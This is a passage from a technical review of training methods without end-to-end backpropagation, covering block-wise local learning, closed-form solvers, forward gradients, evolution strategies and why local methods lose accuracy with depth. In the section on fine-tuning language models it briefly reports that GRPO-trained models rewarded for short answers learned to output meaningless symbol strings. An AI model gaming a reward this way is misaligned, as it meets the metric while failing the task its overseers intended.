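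Experiments on the smaller model also show that the shared readout helps because every head reads the hidden state in the same coordinate system. With linear heads, perplexity was 76.2 for SOLO and 81.7 for private readouts. The researchers then rotated the shared matrix differently for each head. This kept the matrix's information intact but gave each head a different coordinate system, and perplexity rose to 89.4. Fixed random matrices did badly, but sharing one across all the heads (104.4) was better than giving each head its own (116.4). In a transformer each layer adds its output to its input, so coordinates carry over from one block to the next, and a shared readout lets all the blocks use the same ones. The shared readout also makes the intermediate blocks' predictions easy to read.

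Sharing a readout between blocks gave no consistent benefit on images. An image classifier usually has fewer classes than hidden units, and in that case even a random readout hurts performance only slightly. In these language experiments, the vocabulary was 26 to 85 times as large as the hidden state, and a random readout raised perplexity by 22 to 31% compared with a private one.

### Memory, speed and extra computation

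The memory savings matter most when a model is too large for one processor. In pipeline training, each graphics processor holds one stage, a group of consecutive layers, and small batches pass through the stages in turn. With backpropagation, the first of eight stages must store the activations of eight small batches while it waits for their gradients to return, whereas a SOLO stage stores the activations of only one. In a 96-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters on eight processors, SOLO cut peak activation memory from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes.

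Backpropagation also leaves stages idle at the start and end of every training step. With eight stages and 24 small batches, the idle share is 7/31, or 23%. Making the small batches larger uses each processor more efficiently but leaves fewer batches per step, so the idle share grows. The standard pipeline schedule peaked at 50,600 tokens per second with four sequences in each small batch. SOLO had no gradients to wait for and enough spare memory to use 16 sequences, and it reached 72,900 tokens per second, 1.44 times as many. An interleaved schedule for backpropagation was 7% faster than the standard one at four sequences, which would reduce SOLO's advantage to about 1.35 times.

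SOLO's stages send activations forward but no gradients back, which halves the traffic between them. Over a simulated slow connection of 1 gigabit per second, SOLO lost 1.2% of its speed and backpropagation lost 51%. This is why local learning interests people who want to train models across scattered machines.

The heads account for most of the extra computation. SOLO's two-layer heads add 11 to 13% to the computation per token with two blocks, and about 32% with four blocks at 2 billion parameters. In Moon and colleagues' smaller models, transformer heads for four blocks added 78% at 125 million parameters and 39% at 400 million. At 125 million parameters, one head needed more computation than the three-layer block it trained, mainly because every head has to score 32,000 tokens. Both studies compared local learning with backpropagation at the same number of training tokens, without adjusting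 for this extra computation.

The balance between SOLO's overhead and its savings depends on the number of layers in each block. On the 24-layer design used for the accuracy tests, SOLO ran at 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of pipeline backpropagation at the same batch size. In a comparison on four processors, each processor held a full copy of the 2-billion-parameter model under SOLO and a share of it under backpropagation. SOLO processed 53,000 tokens per second with two blocks and 46,000 with four, compared with 62,000 for backpropagation. It used 11% less memory than backpropagation with two blocks and 44% less with four.

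The 1.44-fold speedup and the near-match in accuracy come from different models. The speed test used artificial tokens and eight blocks of 12 layers, with copies of the readout refreshed every 50 steps. In a separate test with four blocks, refreshing the copies at that interval raised perplexity by only 0.3%. But Yin and colleagues have not reported how well an eight-block model learns, and in every language experiment so far, more blocks have meant a larger loss.

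## Solving for the weights directly and searching without derivatives

Block-wise training shortens the path each gradient travels, but it still updates the weights in many small gradient steps. Closed-form methods instead find a layer's weights in a single matrix calculation. Perturbation and evolutionary methods make random changes, measure how well the network does, and move toward the changes that helped.

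### Random features

The simplest closed-form method gives the hidden layers random weights, never changes them, and solves for the output weights. Let A be the table of hidden activities, with one row per training example, and Y the table of desired outputs. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, this is the least-squares solution from the first section. A program can add up AᵀA and AᵀY example by example, so it needs only one pass through the data.

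Random features aren't tailored to the task, so a network may need a huge number of them. *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection* (O'Shea and Rajendran, 2026) compared them with trained layers in networks of the same design. On Fashion-MNIST, random features reached 84.0% accuracy, against 88.4% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 they reached 40.6%, about what a linear classifier gets from the raw pixels.

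### Forward Projection

O'Shea and Rajendran's own method, Forward Projection, solves for the hidden weights too. The regression needs a target for each hidden unit, which the method makes from the layer's input and the label. It handles one layer at a time:

1. Compute the activities a that enter the layer for every training example.
2. Multiply a by a fixed random matrix Q, and the label y by another fixed random matrix U. Keep only the signs and add them: target = sign(aQ) + sign(yU).
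3. Use ridge regression to find the weights that best predict these targets from a.
4. Run the data through the solved layer and start on the next one.

A hidden unit's target is the sum of a label term and an input term, each +1 or −1, so it is 2, 0 or −2. The label term is the same for every example of a class. If a unit's label term is +1 for sandals, its target for a sandal is 2 or 0, while its target for a class with a label term of −1 is 0 or −2. The unit learns to respond more strongly to sandals than to that class, and keeps some information about the input.

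Without the input term, the ten classes would give at most ten different rows of targets, so the solved weight matrix would have a rank of at most ten, however wide the layer. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, Forward Projection did better than both label-only targets, which did worse as the last hidden layer got wider, and random features, which did worse as it got narrower.

| Test accuracy | Forward Projection | Random features | Local supervision | Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
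|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 84.0% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Gene promoters in DNA sequences | 81.8% | 72.2% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 87.4% |
| Heart attacks in electrocardiograms | 86.5% | 83.4% | 86.1% | 69.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 40.6% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 54.8% |

Local supervision trains each layer by gradient descent on its own classifier. Among the methods without end-to-end training, Forward Projection had the highest accuracy on all four tasks, but it led local supervision by only 0.4 points on two of them. O'Shea and Rajendran also reported area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks the right class above the wrong ones. Local supervision was ahead by that measure on every task except gene promoters.

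The CIFAR-10 comparison is weak. Backpropagation reached only 54.8%, and predictive coding reached 28.5%, compared with 72.9% in Lv and colleagues' small network.

With up to 40 training images per class, Forward Projection beat every other method, including backpropagation, at detecting disease in chest X-rays and retinal scans. Backpropagation clearly overfitted when trained on five retinal scans per class, with an area under the curve of 0.87 on the training images and 0.62 on new ones. Even with few images, though, backpropagation was better at telling aeroplanes from cars.

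The method also trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on Fashion-MNIST in 0.34 seconds, while backpropagation took 22.4 seconds and about 12 passes through the data. This speed advantage shrinks in very wide layers because the time to solve the regression grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

Forward Projection needs no signal from the output and no derivatives of activation functions, and its label term makes it possible to read a class prediction from each layer. But solving for one weight requires the correlations among all the layer's inputs, so the rule is local to a layer rather than a connection. O'Shea and Rajendran acknowledge that a brain may have no way to do this calculation. The random targets also contain no information about what later layers need.

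### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine learns from the data which combinations of inputs matter. It starts from a kernel machine, a classical model that compares a new input x with every training example xᵢ. The kernel machine predicts f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where the similarity k falls as the inputs get farther apart. The coefficients come from one exact calculation, α = K⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between training examples and y lists their correct answers.

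An ordinary kernel machine measures distance the same way whatever the task, so it learns no features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, which *Science* published in 2024, made the distance depend on a matrix M:

distance² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

Training then alternates between two calculations:

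1. With M fixed (at first the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance), solve for α.
2. At each training example, find ∇f, the list of slopes of the prediction with respect to each input. Average ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples and use the result as the new M.

The two-input example from the section on Hebbian learning shows the effect. The class depended only on the difference between the inputs, and Oja's rule missed it because the sum varied more. If f depends only on the difference, every list of slopes is a multiple of (1, −1), so M becomes a multiple of [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. Two examples that differ by (1, 1) then have a distance of zero, while two that differ by (1, −1) are far apart. The first fit will also depend partly on the sum, but each round makes M weight the difference more heavily, which improves the next fit. In practice, researchers often use the square root of the averaged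 matrix, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes.

This procedure takes derivatives only with respect to the inputs. It doesn't adjust weights in small steps, and it has no layers for an error signal to pass through.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues derived the method from a hypothesis about ordinary networks, which they call the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz. It proposes that a trained layer's weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW ∝ the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Their proofs cover only special cases, such as training one layer at a time from zero weights.

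The resulting machines achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks covering more than 150 datasets of tabular data, such as medical records or survey answers. The method is harder to apply to images and text because the table K has an entry for every pair of training examples, which would be about 1.6 trillion entries for ImageNet. The machines may also learn differently from neural networks in some settings. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the method to networks already trained with backpropagation, to find directions in their activity that correspond to concepts.

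### The forward gradient

Perturbation methods keep gradient descent but estimate the gradient by trial. The first section described changing one weight at a time, which takes an extra run for each weight. The forward gradient of Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, changes all the weights at once, in three steps:

1. Draw a random direction v, with one number per weight. The numbers are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
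2. In a single forward run, compute the slope of the loss along v.
3. Multiply v by that slope and use the result as the gradient.

The computer gets the slope exactly by calculating each activity's rate of change along with the activity itself. In the two-weight network, take v = (1, 1). The hidden value changes at a rate of 2, the output at 0.8 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.6, and the loss at −0.2 × 2.6 = −0.52. Multiplying this slope by v gives an estimated gradient of (−0.52, −0.52). With v = (1, −1), the slope is −0.12 and the estimate is (−0.12, 0.12), which has the wrong sign for w2. The average of the two estimates is (−0.32, −0.20), the true gradient.

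This holds in general. Let g be the true gradient. The estimate for weight i is

gᵢvᵢ² + Σ gⱼvⱼvᵢ, summed over every other weight j

The average of vᵢ² is 1 and the average of vⱼvᵢ is 0, so the estimate averages gᵢ.

A single estimate can be far off, and the error grows with the number of weights n. Suppose the entries of v come from a normal distribution, which looks the same from every angle. We can then turn the axes so that g lies along the first one. The squared length of the estimate is |g|²·v₁²·(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²). The average of v₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other n − 1 products averages 1, so the total averages (n + 2)|g|². Because the estimate is right on average, its expected squared error is this total minus |g|²:

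expected squared error = (n + 1)|g|²

With 1,000 weights, the expected squared error is 1,001 times the squared length of the gradient, so a typical error is about 32 times as long as the gradient. The slope is a single number that combines the effects of all 1,000 weights, so multiplying it by v gives each weight its own effect plus random noise from the other 999. Averaging over many directions reduces the noise, but it takes 1,001 runs to bring the expected squared error down to |g|². Changing the weights one at a time would give the exact gradient in about as many runs. Directions made only of +1s and −1s are slightly better, with an expected squared error of (n − 1)|g|² for n weights. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) cites a proof that these directions are the best choice for an unbiased estimate.

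The noise requires smaller training steps. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step size is n + 2 times smaller than with the exact gradient, and each step makes n + 2 times less progress.

The random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Their cosine similarity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of weights (*Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, 2025). *How to guess a gradient* (2023) measured a similarity of about 0.0003 in a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. A network of that size has roughly 7 million weights, so 1/√n is about 0.0004.

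Baydin and colleagues nevertheless reported that forward gradients trained small networks on MNIST up to twice as fast as backpropagation, and in one case more than four times as fast. A forward-gradient step took about 60% as long as a backpropagation step in their fully connected network. But they ran both methods at the same learning rates, 0.0002 or less, far below what plain gradient descent can normally use on MNIST. Such small steps help forward gradients by averaging out their noise, but they slow backpropagation unnecessarily.

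### Fewer things to perturb

Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, reduced the noise by perturbing activities instead of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights but only 1,000 activities, so far fewer quantities vary at once. They used the perturbations to estimate each unit's error signal, then multiplied it by the layer's input to get the weight gradients. This cuts the variance by a factor equal to the number of inputs, but requires storing the activities.

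They also split the network into parts with separate losses, one for each combination of block, image patch and group of channels, so fewer perturbed activities affect each loss. One of their larger networks had about a quarter of a million losses.

| Test error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, one final loss | 2.41% | 33.62% | 36.82% |
| Perturbed weights, one final loss | 8.56% | 55.95% | 97.71% |
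| Perturbed activities, one final loss | 3.76% | 59.72% | 98.83% |
| Perturbed activities, local losses | 2.55% | 30.68% | 58.37% |
| Exact gradients, local losses | 2.81% | 33.84% | 54.37% |

On ImageNet, perturbation alone learned almost nothing, and adding local losses brought the error down to 58.37%. The bottom row shows that local losses accounted for 17.6 of the 21.6 points between the best perturbation method and backpropagation, and noisy gradients for the other 4. The lower error on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for perturbation, because the network trained with backpropagation fitted the training images perfectly but generalised badly. Each network's last layer also used exact gradients.

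### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need only a score for the whole network. A program makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well. If εₖ is the noise in copy k, Rₖ its score, N the number of copies and α a step size, the update is

change in weights = α · (1/N) · Σ Rₖεₖ

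In the two-weight network, let the score be minus the loss, and let the four copies change each weight by +0.1 or −0.1:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.9) | 1.08 | −0.0032 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.84 | −0.0128 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0.72 | −0.0392 |
| (0.4, 0.7) | 0.56 | −0.0968 |

Multiplying each score by its noise, averaging the products, and dividing by the noise size of 0.1 gives an update direction of (0.30, 0.17). The exact downhill direction is (0.32, 0.20). Despite its name, the method is hill climbing on the average score of nearby networks, using a noisy gradient estimate much like the forward gradient. Because it only compares scores, it works even if the network contains operations with no slope, such as rounding to whole numbers.

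Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation but aren't local, because every weight's update uses the same scores, which depend on running the entire network. A score also doesn't show how much each layer contributed to the result.

Running many copies takes a lot of computation, since each has its own weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of random numbers. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a copy then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. A graphics processor can multiply by the shared weights for all the copies together, then add a quickly computed correction for each. This made training more than a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. The noise in each copy is very restricted, but summing over many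 copies largely removes the restriction.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch, a six-layer recurrent network of width 256 whose weights were all 8-bit integers. With 1,048,576 copies per update, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58.

Both scores are poor. A loss of 3.40 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 10.6 equally likely characters, while strong language models score below 1 bit per byte on similar text. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it had only about 5 million weights and used plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimisers that transformers normally need. EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. The experiment shows that evolution strategies can train an integer network that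 ordinary backpropagation can't handle directly, but it doesn't show that they can compete with backpropagation at pretraining.

### Fine-tuning large language models

Evolution strategies have done better at adjusting models that backpropagation has already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using just 30 noisy copies per update. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely, raised it by 21.4.

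Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for short answers. In some settings GRPO learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did this in four runs at each setting. They suggest that evolution strategies favour regions of weights where most nearby models score well, so a trick that works only for one exact set of weights gains little.

Evolution strategies lost their lead over GRPO when Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4% and evolution strategies 53.0%. Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.8% for GRPO and 37.3% for evolution strategies on the same model and puzzle, so much of the original lead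 probably came from weak GRPO runs. Across four mathematics and reasoning tasks and two models, evolution strategies mostly scored within about 4 points of GRPO, though they trailed by 22 on Countdown with a small Llama model.

To see what the Qwen model lost during Countdown training, Abdi and colleagues also tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies changed most of them.

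The error formula predicts that with 1.5 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise in each update will be roughly 7,000 times as long as the useful part. Training can still work if most of that noise has little effect on the Countdown score, which fits Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that only a small number of directions matter for fine-tuning. But changes that don't affect Countdown can still damage other abilities, which may explain the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues measured. They used only one model and one test, and more copies would reduce the noise.

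### Searching for activities instead of weights

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, moved the search from the weights to the activities, which are far fewer. They used an untrained convolutional network with three blocks and a classifier. For each training image, the search worked upward through the network:

1. Create 240 versions of a block's activities by adding noise.
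2. Run each version through the rest of the network and score how much probability the correct class receives.
3. Keep the best 20, blend random pairs of them, add new noise, and repeat for 100 to 300 generations.
4. Fix the best version and move up to the next block.

Gradient descent then trained a deeper network to reproduce the activities found this way. The convolutional layers received no gradient from the classification loss, but the training still used backpropagation to match the target activities.

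| Test accuracy | Gradient descent on the labels | Searched targets for every block | No target for the first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 88.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 61.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, augmented images | 93.0% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100, augmented images | 71.8% | 66.5% | 69.2% |

The results were close without data augmentation, but the approach did better on augmented images when the first block had no target and learned from gradients sent down by the blocks above. The search also took a lot of computation. The published settings imply about 112,000 candidate evaluations per training image, compared with 90 passes through the data for the gradient descent that followed.

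Vegesna and Dahal aimed to find a wider variety of solutions than gradient descent does, and the trained networks did develop different internal activities. They haven't yet shown that this variety improves generalisation.

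## Why local learning loses accuracy as networks grow deeper

Before 2018, researchers had tested most biologically inspired learning rules on little beyond MNIST. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, ran the first systematic test of whether such rules scale. They compared feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation with backpropagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their ImageNet network was locally connected, so each unit received input from a small patch of the image. Units at different positions didn't share weights, because a brain has no known way to keep distant synapses equal.

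Some of the methods came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but none did on ImageNet. Backpropagation reached 28.6% top-1 accuracy there, while feedback alignment reached 6.9% and the best version of target propagation reached 1.7%. Direct feedback alignment didn't run because its feedback matrices needed more than 16 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Later work has improved on most of these results. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) disputed the conclusion within months, using feedback weights that shared only their signs with the forward weights. Al Mubasher and Awad list product feedback alignment, a newer relative of feedback alignment, which comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet with ResNet-18. Equilibrium propagation has come within 1.5 points of backpropagation on ImageNet, and training in two blocks has come within about 0.2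 points.

The pattern that Bartunov and colleagues found has lasted better than their numbers. Local methods still tend to fall behind as networks get deeper. Settling networks and perturbation methods have their own reasons for this, since the error signal shrinks on its way down or disappears in noise. Networks whose layers train on separate losses have neither problem, yet they fall behind too. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues set out to explain why in *The Price of Locality*. They also trained about twenty methods on plain convolutional networks of three, six and nine layers. Some of their CIFAR-10 results were:

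| Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 79.3% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| AugLocal | 80.7% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Classification loss on every layer, all trained at once | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Classification loss on every layer, trained one at a time | 78.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Scalable Forward-Forward | 80.5% | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Difference target propagation | 75.5% | 66.8% | 56.9% |

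Only target propagation got much worse with depth. More often, extra layers didn't help. Training every layer at once on its own classification loss beat backpropagation by 3 points with three layers, but six more layers added almost nothing, while they added 7 points for backpropagation. AugLocal kept up with backpropagation as layers were added because it is barely local in this test. It gives the first of nine layers a head eight layers deep, so that layer's gradient passes through about as many layers as it would under backpropagation.

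### Early layers discard what later layers need

Suppose an image has three features, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. The label is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and c matches the label 80% of the time. A first layer trained through its own linear head gains nothing from a or b, because each is equally common in both classes. It learns to pass on c, which gives 80% accuracy, and its local loss doesn't reward keeping a or b. A later layer could classify every image correctly by comparing a with b, but the first layer may have already discarded them. With end-to-end training, the first layer's gradient would reflect the later layer's use of a and b.

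Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, found evidence of this in a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. They cut the network into equal blocks, gave each a simple classifier, and saw the test error rise with the number of blocks:

| Blocks | 1 (end to end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.4% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |

They then froze the trained networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer's output. In early layers, the classifier was far more accurate for the locally trained networks than for the end-to-end network, but the locally trained networks improved little in later layers and the end-to-end network eventually overtook them. They also estimated how much information each layer kept about the image, by training a decoder to reconstruct it, and about the label, by training a new convolutional network to classify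 images from the layer's output. Both kinds of information dropped within the first few blocks of the locally trained networks, whereas in the end-to-end network image information fell gradually and label information stayed level.

These estimates depend on how good the decoder and the new classifier are, so some of the "lost" information could still be present in a form that they can't easily use. The effect of the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed is more convincing evidence. Training with their reconstruction loss, InfoPro, reached accuracy comparable to that of end-to-end training with 40% or less of the memory. Moon and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat from one block of a language model to the next, which fits the same explanation.

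Moon and colleagues also cite a proof by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that points to a different problem. For certain restricted classes of functions, lower layers learn slightly wrong features at first, and only joint training with the layers above corrects them. On this account, a locally trained block could pass on all the information in its input and still limit the network's accuracy, because it gets no signal from later layers to correct its features.

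### Layers that learn at once give each other moving targets

The two-weight network shows how updating one block can make another block's output wrong. Suppose the upper block has reached the best weight for its input, w2 = 1, so that h = 1 gives the correct output of 1. The lower block's next local update raises w1 from 0.5 to 0.548 and h to 1.096. The upper block hasn't changed, but its output is now wrong by 0.096. Backpropagation also changes every layer at once, but all the changes use the gradient of the same loss, so together they lower it if the steps are small enough.

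Wu and colleagues analysed this problem for the original Forward-Forward algorithm. In their network, each of L layers adds 1/L of its output to its input. They first considered a single layer that trains while the others stay fixed, and proved that its loss ℒ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ 2μ(ℒ − ℒ*)

Here ℒ* is the lowest loss the layer can reach nearby, and μ is a positive constant. The slope can't be small while the loss is far above ℒ*, so gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess loss at each step.

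They then let all the layers train together. If V_k is the excess loss after k steps, averaged over the layers, and η is the step size, then

V_k ≤ (1 − ημ/2)^k · V₀ + constant · e^(2ρ) · β/μ²

In this formula, ρ limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, and β limits how sharply the loss curves. The first term shrinks toward zero, leaving the second as the error floor, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the layers shifting each other's inputs.

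The proof holds only while the weights stay near their random starting values. This is most plausible in very wide networks early in training, and Wu and colleagues don't establish it for long runs in which the features change substantially. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so the loss is guaranteed to fall roughly to the floor but may fall further. The floor doesn't explicitly depend on the number of layers, so it can't by itself explain why deeper networks lose accuracy.

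To check that the floor on excess loss was real, Wu and colleagues trained networks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers for 200,000 steps to separate two clouds of points, 100 in all. The excess loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then slowed near a level that depended on depth. But the step size, 5/(50 + t) at step t, had already shrunk about twentyfold by step 1,000, which would slow training even if no layer disturbed another. A run with the lower layers frozen would help distinguish the effect of the shrinking step size from that of layers disturbing each other.

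Other experiments suggest that moving targets aren't the main problem. Freezing each layer before the next one starts training removes them, but in Wu and colleagues' comparison this scored 5 points lower at nine layers than training all the layers at once, though the two methods also differ in other details. Mansur and Zylberberg froze their layers too, and at ordinary widths greedy training still trailed end-to-end training. Widening their eight-layer network 16-fold raised its accuracy by 12.0 points with greedy training and by only 0.07 with end-to-end training. Because the greedy network had no moving targets, the extra width can't have helped by removing them, but it does give each layer room to keep more information.

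### Error signals lose variety

Bartunov and colleagues had already noticed that a layer learns poorly if its targets are too alike. In the original difference target propagation, an ordinary gradient supplies the target for the last hidden layer. When they replaced it with a target sent down from the correct label, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped substantially. With ten classes, the downward path starts from one of only ten labels, while the layer below may have 1,000 units. Adding 512 random features of the hidden layer to the output gave the path more information and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

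Wu and colleagues measured this variety with the effective rank. Take the error signals that a layer receives for many images, find the independent directions along which they vary, and let a₁, a₂, … be the amount of signal along each one. The effective rank is

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

A signal spread equally over four directions has an effective rank of 4. If the amounts along the four directions are 9, 1, 0 and 0, the effective rank is (9 + 1)²/(9² + 1²) = 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the signal lies along one direction.

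Under Forward-Forward with squared goodness, a layer's error signal is its activity vector multiplied by a single number. If two images produce activity vectors that point in the same direction, their error signals do too. Wu and colleagues argue that depth pushes the activity vectors for different images toward the same direction. They track the similarity between every pair of images at each layer, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. If every similarity reaches 1, the layer can't distinguish between any of the images.

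Their theorem gives conditions under which the similarities approach 1 exponentially with depth. If each layer shrank the gap between the similarities and 1 by 20%, about 11% of the gap would remain after ten layers and 1% after twenty.

Under backpropagation, the signal at a layer is the output error multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of all the layers above. Two images with identical activities at one layer can still have different output errors if their labels differ. If the Jacobian is nearly the same for every image and its transpose preserves every direction of the output error, the signals at every layer have as many independent directions as the output errors.

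Adding up the effective rank minus one over all the layers gives what Wu and colleagues call effective learning capacity. Under backpropagation it is at least

L · (e^(−8ρ̄) · r − 1)

where r is the effective rank of the errors at the top of the network, and the layers above any given layer stretch or shrink a signal by a factor of at most e^ρ̄. This grows in proportion to depth. Under Forward-Forward the sum stays below a constant. With the factor of 0.8 from the example, it is proportional to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + …, which never exceeds 4 however many layers the network has.

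The assumptions leave much of this unproved:

- The collapse theorem assumes independent random weights in every layer, similarities already close to 1, and a negative average growth rate. These conditions describe an untrained network, which would be the same whichever algorithm trained it next. The crucial claim is that Forward-Forward can't undo the collapse during training, and Wu and colleagues argue for this without proving it.
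- The backpropagation theorem assumes nearly the same Jacobian for every image. They measured this in untrained networks with random inputs, where the largest deviation fell from 1.14 with 4 layers to 0.21 with 64. In trained networks, Lin, Fan and colleagues built their surrogate method on the opposite premise, that the Jacobian differs too much between inputs for one matrix to stand in for it.
- The lower limit for backpropagation can be empty. Output errors on a ten-class task have at most nine independent directions, so the limit falls to zero once the layers above can stretch a signal by more than about 1.3 times.

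The measurements on trained networks are better evidence. In networks of three, six and nine layers, the effective rank of the error signals in the last block stayed between about six and nine under backpropagation. Under Forward-Forward it was lower at every check, and near 1 in the deepest network. Averaged over the layers of a 12-layer network, it was 31.7 under backpropagation and 2.2 under Forward-Forward. The theorem assumes that all images share one Jacobian, which couldn't raise the rank above nine, so much of the variety in backpropagation's error signals probably comes from differences between images.

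Wu and colleagues also tested whether low variety causes low accuracy. At each training step in a three-layer network, they gave the weight update equal strength in every available direction without changing its overall size. Forward-Forward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47.4% to 57.7%, and backpropagation's rose from 77.6% to 79.0%. The gap between the two methods shrank by about 30%, to 21 points, so low variety seems to cause only part of it.

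Local training does not always reduce variety. Mansur and Zylberberg measured how evenly the differences between classes were spread over independent directions. In networks more than eight times the standard width, greedy training spread them more evenly than end-to-end training did.

### How much is locality and how much is the objective

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the same 12-layer convolutional network in blocks of different sizes, varying only how far the goodness gradient could travel.

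| Forward-Forward training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Mean effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.02% | 2.2 |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.09% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.57% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.22% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.21% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.74% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation on the classification loss | 85.67% | 31.7 |

Removing all the gradient cuts between blocks closed 25.7 points of the 32.7-point accuracy gap between strictly local Forward-Forward and backpropagation. Isolation between layers can't explain the remaining 7 points, because the gradient could then reach every layer. The most likely cause is the objective, since telling real data from wrong data is a cruder task than choosing among ten classes. But Wu and colleagues report backpropagation only as a separate reference, so other differences in the setup may contribute. Joining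 blocks also reduces the number of heads and optimisers, so the 25.7-point gain isn't purely an effect of how far the gradient travels.

The last column does not fit the variety explanation well, because accuracy rose by 14 points when blocks grew from two layers to four, while the effective rank stayed at 5.1.

### More cuts or bigger models?

Wu and colleagues also trained five language models, with every layer as its own block, and found that the gap widened as the models grew. The figures in brackets are multiples of backpropagation's perplexity.

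| Parameters | Layers | Backpropagation | Forward-Forward | Local cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 2 | 138 | 516 (3.73) | 166 (1.20) |
| 16M | 4 | 68 | 313 (4.59) | 84 (1.22) |
| 30M | 6 | 48 | 275 (5.74) | 64 (1.33) |
| 51M | 8 | 39 | 256 (6.55) | 54 (1.38) |
| 124M | 12 | 28 | 258 (9.19) | 42 (1.51) |

In block-wise training, by contrast, the gap with backpropagation has narrowed as models grew. The gap that Moon and colleagues reported with four blocks shrank between 125 and 400 million parameters, and the perplexity gap that Yin and colleagues reported for SOLO nearly halved between 340 million and 2 billion parameters.

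A difference in the number of cuts could explain why these findings disagree. Wu and colleagues' models grew from 2 to 12 layers, which raised the number of cuts from 1 to 11, while the block-wise studies kept the number of cuts fixed. The widening gap could be attributed to size only if it also widened with the number of cuts held constant.

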